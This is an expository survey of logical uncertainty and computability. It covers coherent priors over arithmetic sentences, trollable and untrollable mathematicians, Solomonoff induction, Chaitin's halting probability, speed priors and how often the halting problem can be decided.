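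The proof needs a stronger fact. A *separator* is a program that stops on every sentence, outputs "yes" for each theorem of PA and outputs "no" for each sentence that PA refutes. For independent sentences it may output either. If a separator existed, someone could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and passes to the separator the sentence "p, run on its own text, outputs 1". D outputs 0 if the separator's answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If D outputs 1 when run on its own text, PA can prove this by checking the run, so the separator must have answered "yes" and D must have output 0. If D outputs 0, PA refutes the sentence, so the separator must have answered "no" and D must have output 1. Either way there is a contradiction, so no separator exists.

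A program that computed a coherent assignment P would give us one. Go through the list of all sentences again, and choose either A or not-A at each step so that the conjunction of all the choices has a positive probability. This is always possible. If C is the conjunction so far, then

P(C and A) + P(C and not-A) = P(C) > 0,

so at least one of the two terms is positive. We can find a positive one by computing both more and more precisely until one of them is clearly above 0. Since P gives probability 0 to anything that PA refutes, the choices never conflict with PA. They include every theorem and no refutable sentence. To decide what to output for a given sentence, the separator only has to go down the list and see which way the choice went. Mercier and colleagues use this argument to conclude that no coherent assignment is computable: following a path of positive probability would compute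 a complete consistent extension of PA, and there is no computable one.

A program also can't approximate every probability from below, with guesses that only rise towards the right value. Each guess would be a lower bound, and since P(A) = 1 − P(not-A), a lower bound for P(not-A) gives an upper bound for P(A). If the program has reached 0.62 for A and 0.35 for not-A, then P(A) is between 0.62 and 0.65. This gap shrinks towards zero as both guesses converge, so we could compute every probability as precisely as we like, which we have just shown to be impossible. Approximation from above is impossible for the same reason.

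A coherent assignment can therefore be limit-computable at best. Many coherent assignments are limit-computable, and Lindenbaum's construction gives no reason to prefer the one it produces.

### Drawing axioms at random

Between 2012 and 2014 several researchers tried to design a sensible coherent assignment. They called it a *prior*, because a reasoner would start from it and update on what she learned.

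Abram Demski proposed in 2012 to build a theory by drawing its axioms at random. Every sentence has a positive weight, the weights add up to 1, and longer sentences tend to weigh less. The process repeatedly draws a sentence with probability equal to its weight, and accepts it only if it is consistent with everything accepted so far. For every sentence, the process eventually accepts either it or its negation, and the sentence's prior probability is the chance that the process accepts it. If the process accepts the axioms of PA before the first draw, the probabilities are coherent with PA.

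A toy version has three sentences, A, not-A and C, with weights of ½, ¼ and ¼. Suppose that A and C contradict each other given PA, but that the shortest proof of this is very long.

- If the process draws A first, which has a chance of ½, it discards the other two.
- If it draws not-A first, which has a chance of ¼, it discards A and later accepts C.
- If it draws C first, which also has a chance of ¼, it discards A and later accepts not-A.

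Each of the three sentences therefore has a probability of ½. Now consider a program that simulates the process but has not yet found the long proof. It finds nothing incompatible with C, so it always accepts C. It accepts A only if it draws A before not-A, which happens with probability ⅔. The program's estimates are therefore ⅔ for A and 1 for C. When it finds the proof, both estimates fall to ½.

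Appel (2018) explains in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* that computing the exact prior requires a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts. Without one, the process cannot establish that a sentence is consistent with the others, because a search that has found no contradiction might still find one later. A program can therefore only approach the prior in the limit. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents a variant, by Benja Fallenstein, Demski and a colleague, that draws programs instead of sentences. Since one short program can list infinitely many sentences, this variant can give a positive probability to a theory with infinitely many axioms, such as PA.

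Hutter and colleagues defined a prior by listing all the sentences that are true in at least one structure of a suitable kind, picking one such structure for each sentence, and giving the ith structure a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights (½, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen structures in which it is true. Every sentence on the list therefore has a positive probability, which matters because Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability of 0.

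The suitable structures are roughly those in which every object has a name, which ensures that the prior also satisfies Gaifman's condition. The probability of a general law can therefore keep rising as more instances are observed. But as described above, once we take the axioms of arithmetic as given in the language of arithmetic alone, every true sentence has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. No program can produce the list of structures, either. Hutter and colleagues give a second recipe that goes through all the sentences and divides the available probability between each sentence and its negation, but they add that it is not an algorithm, because no program can decide which sentences are satisfiable.

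Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal gave more weight to computational efficiency. He wanted an algorithm that could run in practice, so he required the probabilities to respect only some of the logical relations between sentences. As a result, they are not fully coherent at any finite stage. In that respect the proposal resembles Gaifman's limited sets, and the impossibility proof does not apply to it because that proof covers only fully coherent assignments.

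Coherence also does little to ensure that the probabilities are good. Hahn's write-up of a workshop discussion of these priors lists some properties that a good one should have. One is that a sentence of length ℓ that logic does not rule out should have a probability of at least 2 to the power −ℓ, so that no simple hypothesis gets a very low probability. Demski's process can meet this requirement with suitable weights, because the first draw may produce the sentence.

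Hahn also requires probabilities to reflect known statistics. If a reasoner learns that 90% of the sentences F(0), F(1), …, F(N) are true and knows nothing else that bears on F(7), she should give F(7) a probability of about 0.9. Hahn reports that the priors of Demski and Hutter fail this test. Demski's can fail because it gives shorter sentences more weight. If a sentence's weight halves with every added symbol, F(7) has twice the weight of its negation, which is one symbol longer. Suppose the process has accepted the 90% claim but has settled few of the individual cases. It can still accept either F(7) or its negation without contradiction, since the claim allows many exceptions. If it next draws one of the two, the odds are two to one in favour of F(7), and they would be the same if the claim had been that 60% were true.

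This failure is serious because we would also naturally base the probability of a digit of π on a frequency, not on the length of a sentence.

### Learning general claims from instances

Even a reasoner that doesn't meet Gaifman's full condition should be able to learn from examples. If a program has confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for billions of even numbers, it seems reasonable to become more confident of the conjecture and, if it is true, to approach certainty as the checking continues forever. In July 2013, Will Sawin and Demski found that this modest requirement has an unwelcome consequence. They worked on the problem at a workshop hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the result.

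Sawin and Demski's theorem concerns two kinds of sentence. A Π₁ sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, has the form "every x has F", where a program can check F for any given number. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that G(x, y)", where a program can check G for any given pair of numbers. The twin prime conjecture is a Π₂ sentence because it states that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. They proved that if a computable process of this kind gives every true Π₁ sentence a probability that approaches 1, and its limiting probabilities satisfy some plausible coherence conditions, then it gives some true Π₂ sentences limiting probabilities as close to 0 as you like.

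If a process has coherent limiting probabilities, a short argument shows this. Suppose the Π₂ sentence "for every x there is a y such that G(x, y)" is false. Then, for some number m, "no y satisfies G(m, y)" is a true Π₁ sentence, so its probability approaches 1. It contradicts the Π₂ sentence, whose probability must therefore approach 0. Now suppose that every true Π₂ sentence ended up above some fixed level, such as 1%. Then a program could guess "true" whenever the current probability was above 0.5% and "false" otherwise, and its guesses would eventually settle on the right answer for every Π₂ sentence. But "this program halts on every input" is a Π₂ sentence, and no program can make guesses that settle correctly on all sentences of that form. So some true Π₂ sentence must end up at 1% or less, and the same holds for any other positive level.

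The argument applies to any coherent assignment that a program can approach in the limit and that gives every true Π₁ sentence probability 1. It does not apply to the limiting probabilities of Garrabrant and colleagues' method, which stay below 1 for every sentence that has no proof. A prior can learn true generalisations from their instances, but it will then give some true sentences with one more quantifier a probability close to 0.

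### Steering a reasoner with true theorems

Since no coherent assignment is computable, a practical reasoner might start with a computable prior that, like Garber's theory, respects only "and", "or" and "not". She would then learn the rest of mathematics by using Bayes' rule to update on each theorem when she sees its proof. Her opinions would presumably settle down as she saw more proofs.

Demski shows in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that someone who chooses which proofs to show a mathematician can move her probability for an unsettled sentence up and down as much as he likes, without telling her anything false. The version below, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, assumes that the prior gives no theorem a probability of 0 and, for simplicity, that a program computes the probabilities as exact fractions.

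Let x be a sentence with a probability between 0 and 1. Then there is a theorem t that she considers no more likely than not if x is true, so P(t given x) ≤ ½. If there were no such theorem, every theorem would have a probability above ½ given x, and every refutable sentence would have one below ½, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by computing their probabilities given x and comparing them with ½, but we have seen that no separator exists.

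The manipulator finds such a theorem t and shows her a proof of "x implies t". This is a theorem too, since anything implies a theorem. Before the update, her odds on x are P(x) to P(not-x). The update removes the cases in which x is true and t is false. It removes nothing from the cases in which x is false, because there the implication holds automatically. Her new odds are therefore

P(x and t) to P(not-x),

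and since P(x and t) ≤ ½P(x), the odds have fallen by at least half. Her updated probabilities are still computable and still respect "and", "or" and "not", so the manipulator can do it again with another theorem. If she started at even odds, ten such proofs bring her to 1,024 to 1 against x or lower. To raise her confidence in x, he applies the same trick to not-x. As long as nothing has driven x all the way to 0 or 1, he can alternate between the two for ever.

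The trick works because "x implies t" looks to her like a surprising consequence of x, and surprising consequences count against a claim. Demski compares this to the Banach–Tarski theorem, which uses the axiom of choice to show that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Some people trust the axiom less after learning this. In the manipulator's examples, however, t is true whether or not x is, so the implication is no evidence for or against x. She cannot see this until she has a proof of t.

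The manipulator can also mislead her about sentences that she will later prove or refute, and keep her confidently wrong until then. So the problem matters even if it hardly matters what anybody believes about sentences that will never have a proof. It could also arise without a manipulator, since a reasoner who searches for proofs herself might find them in a misleading order. Demski regards this as the greater concern. He also tried having her update on the fact that t has a proof instead of on t, but a similar trick works against that.

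A colleague suggested to Demski that the reasoner's mistake was to ignore how the evidence reached her. If someone shows you only the blue balls from a pit, you should not conclude that most of the balls in it are blue. A reasoner who took into account how the proofs were chosen might not be misled.

### Eisenstat's prior and its cost

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) presents a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that partly follows this advice. The prior draws sentences at random in the same way as Demski's, but with two changes. First, the process discards a sentence only if it contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", which a program can check in finite time. Second, the reasoner treats the sequence as a model of the order in which she will hear of theorems. If the fifth theorem she sees proved is t, she updates on "the fifth sentence in the sequence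 is t", not just on "t is true".

The swings in her probabilities are then limited. Suppose the process draws x with a weight of 5% and not-x with a weight of 2%. However many implications she has seen, as long as they do not settle x, the next sentence in the sequence has at least a 5% chance of being x and at least a 2% chance of being not-x. Her probability for x therefore stays between 5% and 98%.

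The same fact makes the prior computable. Each draw has at least a 7% chance of settling x, so the chance that x is still unsettled after 64 draws is at most 0.93⁶⁴, which is below 1%. A program can therefore calculate in advance how many draws it must consider to reach any desired accuracy. It can't do this with Demski's original prior, because a contradiction may turn up at any time.

Her opinions also converge. Suppose nobody ever proves or refutes x. We can choose a finite set of unsettled sentences so large that the process will almost certainly draw x or not-x before it draws any unsettled sentence outside the set. There are only finitely many ways to mark the sentences in the set true or false, so she will eventually have seen enough theorems to rule out every marking that will ever be ruled out. After that, new theorems can hardly affect her probability for x. Demski concludes that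 the limit depends only on which theorems she eventually sees, not their order. If she sees every theorem of PA, her limiting probabilities are coherent. Each day's probabilities are computable but incoherent, and only their limit is coherent, so this does not conflict with the impossibility proof.

The guarantee is weak for most sentences. As a commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out, the weights add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given level. For example, at most a hundred can have a weight of 1% or more. If a sentence has a weight of 2⁻²⁰ and its negation has half of that, the reasoner's probability for the sentence can still fall below one in a million and rise above 99.9999%. A manipulator can therefore move the probability of nearly every sentence almost as far as before, although he can't keep moving it up and down for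 ever.

Settling such a sentence with 99% certainty may also take more than three million draws, and the process has to check each new sentence for consistency with all the earlier ones. The known methods for this check can take exponentially more time as the amount of material grows. Appel notes a related drawback of the prior, which is that it always respects "and", "or" and "not" and so gives probability 1 to every truth that follows from those rules alone, including ones that a computer would take impractically long to verify. This is a weaker form of logical omniscience, whereas a limited reasoner is uncertain about such truths too.

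Eisenstat's reasoner also doesn't learn that she is dealing with a manipulator. Another commenter compares her to someone who has seen a long run of blue blocks and knows that somebody is selecting them, but still expects the next block to come from the original mixture. She can't easily learn to trust a reliable source either. If a program has output a thousand sentences that have all turned out to be theorems, it would be sensible to believe the next one before seeing a proof, but Eisenstat's prior can't represent this pattern.

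In Appel's version, the process also draws small programs that act as rules. Each rule reads the sequence so far and either allows or forbids a proposed next sentence, within a fixed time limit that keeps the probabilities computable. One such rule might be "This program never outputs a falsehood", and the reasoner gains confidence in rules that fit the theorems she sees. But Appel found that a useful rule may at some point forbid both a sentence and its negation. The process then has to drop the rule, so the reasoner expects a pattern that has always held to break down eventually. He considered letting the process stop in such cases and rescaling the probabilities, and reported that a program could still approximate them within known but very loose time bounds.

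## Universal induction and the halting probability, from 1964

Appel's rules are small programs drawn at random. Ray Solomonoff had already based a general theory of prediction on random programs in 1964. He wanted to predict observations rather than theorems. But his theory and Gregory Chaitin's work from the 1970s onward show how much information a reasoner would need to settle the halting problem, and how little of it she can compute.

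### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity. So do the first million binary digits of π, because a short program prints them, and the definition ignores how long the program runs. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so such programs can print fewer than one in a thousand of the n-bit strings.

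The number depends on the programming language, but less than one might expect. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited*, call a machine U *optimal* if, for every other machine V, there is a constant c such that

complexity of x on U ≤ complexity of x on V + c, for every string x.

To build an optimal machine U, we have it read a description of some machine V at the start of each program and then imitate V on the rest. The constant c is the length of V's description. The complexities given by any two optimal machines therefore differ by at most a constant. That constant can be arbitrarily large, so the complexity of a short string can depend mostly on the choice of machine.

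No program can compute the complexity of every string. If one could, a program of a few thousand bits could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. This is a contradiction, because that string's complexity would then be at most a few thousand bits.

### The halting probability

Chaitin used *self-delimiting* programs. The machine reads a program bit by bit and must recognise the end without a marker, so no valid program is the beginning of another. Suppose we feed such a machine with coin tosses. The chance that it reads exactly the program p is 2 to the power −|p|, where |p| is the length of p in bits. These events exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. The *halting probability* Ω is the part of this sum that comes from programs that halt:

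Ω = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that halt.

A toy machine with five programs shows how this works.

| Program | Behaviour | Contribution to Ω |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | halts after 3 steps | 1/2 |
| 10 | runs forever | 0 |
| 110 | halts after 50 steps | 1/8 |
| 1110 | halts after 2,000 steps | 1/16 |
| 1111 | runs forever | 0 |

Here Ω is 11/16, or 0.1011 in binary. Suppose someone knows only the first three bits, 0.101, which equal 5/8. She runs all five programs in parallel and adds up the contributions of those that halt. The total is 1/2 after 3 steps and 5/8 after 50. She then knows that the program 10 will never halt, because it would add another 1/4, and Ω is less than 5/8 + 1/8. She needs the fourth bit to tell whether 1110 or 1111 will halt.

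An optimal machine has infinitely many programs, but the procedure is the same:

1. Take the first n bits of Ω and call the resulting number Ωₙ. The true value is above Ωₙ and below Ωₙ + 2⁻ⁿ.
2. Run all programs in parallel, starting new ones as the run goes on, and add 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p halts.
3. Stop when the total reaches Ωₙ. This must happen eventually, because the total converges to Ω.
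4. Any program of at most n bits that is still running will never halt, since it would add at least 2⁻ⁿ and push the total above Ω.

Surprisingly, the first n bits of Ω are enough to determine which of up to about 2ⁿ programs halt. Chaitin (2003), in *From Philosophy to Program Size*, explains this with a simpler case. If we know how many of 1,023 programs halt, we can find out which ones do by running them all until that many have stopped. That number is between 0 and 1,023, so it takes only ten bits to write. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture halts if and only if the conjecture is false, so enough bits of Ω would settle it. Barmpalias (2017), in *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega*, reports a calculation that, for one particular machine, the first 7,780 bits are enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the primes are distributed.

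Someone given those bits could solve the halting problem for programs of at most n bits, but only after waiting for the total to reach them. The wait grows faster than any computable function of n, for the same reason that the Busy Beaver function does. For any computable f and any large enough n, some program of at most n bits runs for more than f(n) steps before halting, and the procedure can't stop until that program has.

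Without the bits, we can still run the programs and watch the total rise, so Ω is limit-computable. Mercier and colleagues complained that limit-computable quantities come with no guaranteed rate of convergence, and Ω is an extreme case. Barmpalias describes a result that rules out any computable way of speeding up the approximation. For any computable rule for waiting longer, such as running 2ᵗ steps instead of t, the error after the longer wait is always at least some fixed fraction of the error after the shorter one.

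The first 64 bits of one Ω are known. Calude, Dinneen and Shu, in *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, chose a simple machine whose programs use seven bits per character and examined every program of up to 84 bits, or twelve characters. They ran each one for at most 100 instructions and proved that those still running would never halt. The many longer programs could still have changed any bit of Ω, so the three also proved that all longer programs together contribute less than 2⁻⁶⁸, which fixed the first 64 bits. The method does not extend far, because including longer programs requires new proofs that particular ones never halt.

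### How many bits a theory can settle

Chaitin measured the size of a formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), by the length of the shortest program that lists all its theorems. He proved that if an N-bit theory proves nothing false, it can settle at most N + c bits of Ω, where c depends only on the machine.

The proof begins by showing that the first n bits of Ω have a complexity of at least n minus a constant. A program given those bits can find every halting program of up to n bits, collect their outputs, and print a string that is not among them. No program of n bits or fewer prints that string, so no program much shorter than n bits can produce the first n bits of Ω.

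Now suppose that a theory of N bits settled N + c bits of Ω for some c. These bits need not be consecutive, so let n be the position of the last one. A program could list the theorems until they have settled N + c bits, take the missing n − N − c bits from data included in the program, and print the first n bits of Ω. It would need N bits for the theory, n − N − c bits for the data and a fixed number for the instructions. The total is n − c plus a constant, which is too short if c is large.

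Gödel's theorem shows that each theory has at least one sentence it cannot settle, but not how common such sentences are. Chaitin's theorem gives an infinite list of questions of the same simple form, "is the nth bit of Ω a 1?", of which the theory can settle only finitely many. It also shows that, in the long run, settling a thousand more bits takes about a thousand more bits of axioms. Chaitin remarks in *The Limits of Mathematics* that essentially the only way to get bits of Ω out of a theory is to put them in as axioms.

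The number of bits a theory settles also depends on how we describe the machine. Robert Solovay constructed an optimal machine for which ZFC, the usual set theory, cannot settle even one bit. Calude and colleagues explain that this does not conflict with their 64 bits, because they used a different machine. Chaitin drew broad philosophical conclusions, including that some mathematical facts are true "by accident", but Barmpalias notes that critics have disputed them.

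Ω matters to the theory of probability because it is *algorithmically random*, which means that no computable strategy for betting on its successive bits can win an unlimited amount without going into debt. It is therefore sensible for a reasoner to assign probability one half to a late bit of Ω being 1, however much time she has, as long as some computable rule limits that time. By contrast, assigning probability one tenth to each possible value of a digit of π stops being reasonable once she has time to calculate the digit.

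### Weighing every computable predictor

Solomonoff's theory predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far. Feed coin tosses to an optimal machine that prints its output bit by bit, and let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with the string x. Short programs count for more because coin tosses are more likely to produce them. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x) can be greater than M(x0) + M(x1). A function with this property, and with a value of at most 1 for the empty string, is a *semimeasure*. M is the *universal semimeasure*, because for every semimeasure P that a program can approximate from below there is a constant c such that P(x) ≤ c·M(x) for every x. After seeing x, the theory gives a next bit of 1 the probability

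M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

If some program of k bits prints the whole infinite sequence, the predictions soon become very good. Let the error at each step be the probability given to the wrong bit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the standard bound:

total error over the whole sequence ≤ k ln 2 + a constant.

The total error is bounded because the k-bit program alone keeps M of the first n bits from falling below a fixed multiple of 2⁻ᵏ, however large n is. The product of the probabilities p given to the correct bits is at least as large, so the sum of ln(1/p) over those bits is at most k ln 2 plus a constant. Each error, 1 − p, is at most ln(1/p), so the total error has the same bound. For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most about 693 plus the constant, even over infinitely many predictions.

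A program can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer. We saw that no coherent assignment over the sentences of arithmetic allows this, because a lower bound for not-A would give an upper bound for A. That argument doesn't apply to M, because M(x0) and M(x1) need not add up to M(x). But the predictions are ratios of such values, so their approximations can move up or down, and the predictions are only limit-computable.

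M's predictions cannot be computable. If they were, a program could print a sequence by always choosing the bit that M considers less likely, or 1 in a tie. The error would then be at least ½ at every step, so the total would be infinite. But the sequence would be computable, and by the bound, the total error on a computable sequence is finite.

M also does not solve the problem of logical uncertainty. Calculating it requires knowing which programs print x, so the theory treats the consequences of every hypothesis as already computed. This again assumes logical omniscience, under which a reasoner who is sure that a sequence consists of the digits of π must also be sure of the digit at position 10¹⁰⁰.

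### Taking time into account

An obvious response is to count running time against a hypothesis. In the 1970s Leonid Levin proposed a search that does this, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe a version that works in phases. In phase i it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. Each extra bit of length thus halves the time allowed. A program that prints x in t steps succeeds once i reaches |p| + log₂ t, and the smallest such sum over all programs is the time-penalised complexity of x:

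Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log₂ t over all programs p that print x in t steps.

For a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps, the length plus the base-2 logarithm of the running time is 30, as it is for a 25-bit program that runs for 32 steps. Finding either takes up to 30 phases, and the first k phases take 2ᵏ⁺¹(k − 1) + 2 steps in all, or about 62 billion for k = 30. The search requires no insight into the problem, but its running time includes a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the program to be found.

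In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber turned the search into a predictor, the *speed prior*. Up to a constant factor, it weights each program that prints x by 2^(−2|p|)/t. Filan and colleagues introduced a variant that uses 2^(−|p|)/t, which is Solomonoff's weight divided by the running time. They proved that if a polynomial-time program prints the sequence, each predictor's total error on the first n bits grows no faster than log n. The bound is no longer constant because a program loses weight as its running time grows. The variant also predicts well when the bits come from a random process whose probabilities a polynomial-time program can estimate. Whether Schmidhuber's version does so is an open question.

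Both priors are computable, to within any fixed percentage, but the known methods are slow:

| Weight of a program | Time for an arbitrary string of n bits | Time along a sequence that a polynomial-time program prints |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−2\|p\|)/t (Schmidhuber) | exponential in n | polynomial in n |
| 2^(−\|p\|)/t (Filan and colleagues) | doubly exponential in n | exponential in n |

Filan and colleagues also showed that no polynomial-time program can approximate either prior for all strings. If one could, a polynomial-time program could use it to print the sequence that always contradicts the prediction, and the prior would make errors at every step on a sequence where it should make few. An older method by Vladimir Vovk, from 1989, does run in polynomial time, but the user must fix a polynomial limit in advance, and the method predicts only processes that stay within that limit.

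The speed priors make universal prediction computable. After a long run of π's digits, the program for π outweighs its rivals, so at nearly every position the prior gives almost all its probability to the correct next digit, rather than one tenth to each possible digit. But a reasoner who can't finish the calculation in time can't learn that prediction, because the speed penalty changes a hypothesis's weight without removing the need to work out its consequences.

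### When a pattern fixes only some of the bits

We could try to apply universal induction to mathematics by listing the sentences of arithmetic and writing 1 for each true one and 0 for each false one. No program prints the whole sequence of bits, so the bound of k ln 2 does not apply. But many of the bits follow from earlier ones. If each sentence is followed by its negation, every second bit is the opposite of the one before. If A and "A implies B" are both true and B comes later in the list, the bit for B must be 1. Mathematical facts typically have partial patterns like these but no computable rule that generates them all.

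Bayesian prediction does not learn such patterns automatically. Suppose a reasoner gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the first, all even-numbered bits are 0 and the rest are coin tosses. Under the second, all odd-numbered bits are 0 and the rest are coin tosses. She then sees only zeros. Just before each even-numbered bit, the second hypothesis is twice as likely as the first, so she gives that bit a probability of ⅓ + ⅔ × ½ = ⅔ of being 0. This probability never rises, even though she began with a probability of ½ that all the even-numbered bits are 0.

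M includes many more hypotheses, among them a program that prints only zeros, so it does not fail on this example. In 2011, Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane argued that M's errors on the bits fixed by a computable pattern tend to zero. According to Bauwens and Kuznetsov, the 2011 argument gave no rate of convergence and relied on a proof cited as a private communication, of which no public version could be found.

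In October 2026 Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that, for a pattern that a k-bit program can check, the sum of the squared errors on the fixed bits is at most a constant times k⁴·4ᵏ. Only finitely many errors can therefore exceed any given size. The sum of the unsquared errors is bounded when a program prints the whole sequence, but for some of these patterns it grows at least about as fast as log N/(log log N)² on suitable sequences of N bits.

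The bound is also enormous, at about 10⁶⁸ for k = 100, leaving out the constant, compared with a total error of about 69 when a 100-bit program prints everything. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a bound polynomial in k is possible for patterns in general. They proved one for *online classification*, in which an arbitrary question comes before each answer and only the answers count. If a k-bit program answers every question within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of the squared errors is at most k³(log k)⁴, which is about two billion for k = 100, times a constant that depends on the time limit.

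This setting is close to that of a mathematician who receives questions in no particular order. The bound would still hold if someone asked her whether one number after another is prime and chose the numbers by a rule too complicated to learn. It would not hold for questions about whether programs halt, since no program answers all of those.

The theorems also assume that the predictor is given every earlier bit before it predicts the next. They do not guarantee that M assigns two open conjectures the same probability once it is clear that the conjectures are equivalent. M is also not computable, so a program can only approach its predictions in the limit.

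## Estimating whether a random program halts, from the 1970s

No program can answer every question about halting, but one might still answer most of them. Someone who knew that 30% of the programs of a certain length halt could give a random program of that length a 0.3 probability of halting, just as she could give each possible value of an unknown digit of π a probability of 0.1. An algorithm that recognised most of the programs that halt, and most of those that don't, would let her do better. Researchers have reached very different conclusions about whether this is possible, mainly because some picked machines at random, others program texts, and others texts together with running times.

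*Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) surveys imperfect algorithms for testing whether a program halts. Some answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and are never wrong, while others always answer "yes" or "no" and are sometimes wrong. Both kinds fail on infinitely many programs. If an algorithm failed on only finitely many, adding a list of the right answers for those would produce a perfect halting tester, which is impossible. But for any single program, some algorithm gives the right answer, because its list can include that program. It is therefore more useful to ask what proportion of programs an algorithm fails on.

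### Picking a machine

The most optimistic result concerns Turing machines whose tape has a left end but no right end. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, consider machines with n states and the symbols 0 and 1. Such a machine has 2n instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each instruction gives the symbol to write, the direction to move, and the next state, which may be a special halting state. There are therefore (4(n + 1))²ⁿ machines, all equally likely. The head starts at the left end of a tape full of zeros. If it tries to move further left, it falls off and the computation ends, but this does not count as halting.

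Their algorithm runs the machine until it halts, falls off the tape or enters some state for a second time, which takes about n steps at most. In the first two cases the algorithm knows the answer, and in the third it gives up. The proportion of machines it can decide tends to 1 as n grows, for the following reasons:

1. When a machine enters a new state, its run so far has not used any of that state's instructions. Among all the machines that would have behaved identically up to this point, half now move left and half move right. Until a state repeats, the head therefore moves like a random walk.
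2. If n is much larger than k, almost no machine repeats a state within k steps, because the next state is nearly always one of the many it has not yet entered.
3. By a theorem that George Pólya published in 1921, a random walk on such a tape falls off the left end with probability 1. We can therefore choose k so that the walk almost certainly falls off within k steps, and then choose n large enough for the second point to hold.

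The algorithm's failure rate falls slowly as the number of states, n, grows. The walk survives k steps with probability about 0.8/√k, and a random machine typically repeats a state after about √n steps, so the algorithm fails on roughly 0.8/n^(1/4) of machines. This proportion falls to 1% only when machines have tens of millions of states. Valmari reports a proof that no algorithm can make the failure rate shrink exponentially fast, whatever the shape of the tape.

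*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set *almost decidable* if an algorithm can decide membership for every case in some decidable collection of density 1. The halting problem is almost decidable for these machines, but only because nearly all of them fall off the tape before doing anything interesting. The proportion that halts tends to 0, or to 1 if falling off counts as halting. Valmari calls such a case "an anomaly stealing the result", meaning that the proof succeeds for a reason that has little to do with the original question.

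The proof doesn't carry over to a tape that is infinite in both directions, because there is no end to fall off. The head keeps walking until its states begin to repeat. From then on the machine reuses instructions that the run has already fixed, so its moves are no longer like coin tosses, and the argument gives no information about what happens next. Hamkins and Miasnikov could still decide the machines with no instruction that leads to the halting state. Each of the 2n instructions avoids that state with probability n/(n + 1), so the proportion of such machines is

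(n/(n + 1))²ⁿ, which tends to 1/e², or about 13.5%.

They asked whether any algorithm could decide halting for a proportion of machines tending to 1 on two-sided tapes, or at least for a majority. Bienvenu and colleagues also described the two-sided case as open. *On the generic undecidability of the halting problem for normalized Turing machines* (2017) comes closest to an answer. It covers machines in which states with high numbers may not appear near the beginning of the program. Every Turing machine has an equivalent of this kind, yet no algorithm decides halting for a proportion of them that tends to 1, on either type of tape. But an algorithm can do this for ordinary machines with one-sided tapes, so the theorem can't settle the ordinary two-sided case, which appears to be still open.

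### Picking a program text

The choice of programming language can have just as strong an effect. Valmari imagines a variant of C++ in which a program halts at once unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Adding spaces turns any C++ program into an equivalent one in this variant. But nearly every program in the variant halts immediately, so an algorithm that only checks for the spaces can decide whether almost any of them halts.

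Nancy Lynch had studied such effects in 1974. According to Valmari, she numbered the programs in different ways and looked at the first i of them as i grew. With one numbering, some cautious algorithm fails on a proportion that tends to 0. With another, every cautious algorithm fails on a proportion that tends to 1. With a third, the proportion swings between 0 and 1 forever. She then required the numbering to be *optimal*, meaning that translating programs from any other numbering raises their numbers by at most a constant factor, so programs can't be spread out arbitrarily. For each optimal numbering, there is a positive proportion such that every cautious algorithm fails on at least that proportion of the first i programs once i is large enough.

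A simple argument for such limits uses the program D from the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. D does the opposite of whatever a given algorithm predicts. If each program runs on its own text, the algorithm fails on D and on every other program that halts on the same inputs as D. If these programs make up at least a fixed proportion of the texts of every large length, the failure rate can't fall below that proportion. Valmari could not establish whether C++ has enough equivalent programs for this argument to apply.

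Bienvenu and colleagues proved the limits for any optimal machine, the kind used to define Kolmogorov complexity. Every string of bits counts as a program, there is no separate input, and all strings of at most n bits are equally likely. Their proofs use the number Hₙ of these strings that halt. We can work out which of the strings halt from Hₙ, just as we can from the first n bits of Ω, and Hₙ is hard to compress for the same reason. Describing it takes at least n − c bits for some constant c, even if n is already known.

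Now suppose that an algorithm fails on at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ strings. We could use it to describe Hₙ:

1. Run the algorithm on every string until it has answered for all but 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ of them.
2. Count the "yes" answers. The total differs from Hₙ by at most a small multiple of 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ.
3. Write down the difference, which takes n − d bits plus a constant, and the value of d, which takes about 2 log₂ d bits.

The description has about n − d + 2 log₂ d bits, plus a constant that depends on the algorithm. If d were large, this would be less than n − c. So d has an upper limit, and the algorithm must fail on at least a fixed proportion of the strings of every large length.

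That proportion depends on the algorithm, and may be lower for a better one. But Bienvenu and colleagues show that every algorithm's failure rate exceeds the same positive proportion at infinitely many lengths. Both limits also apply to algorithms that toss coins.

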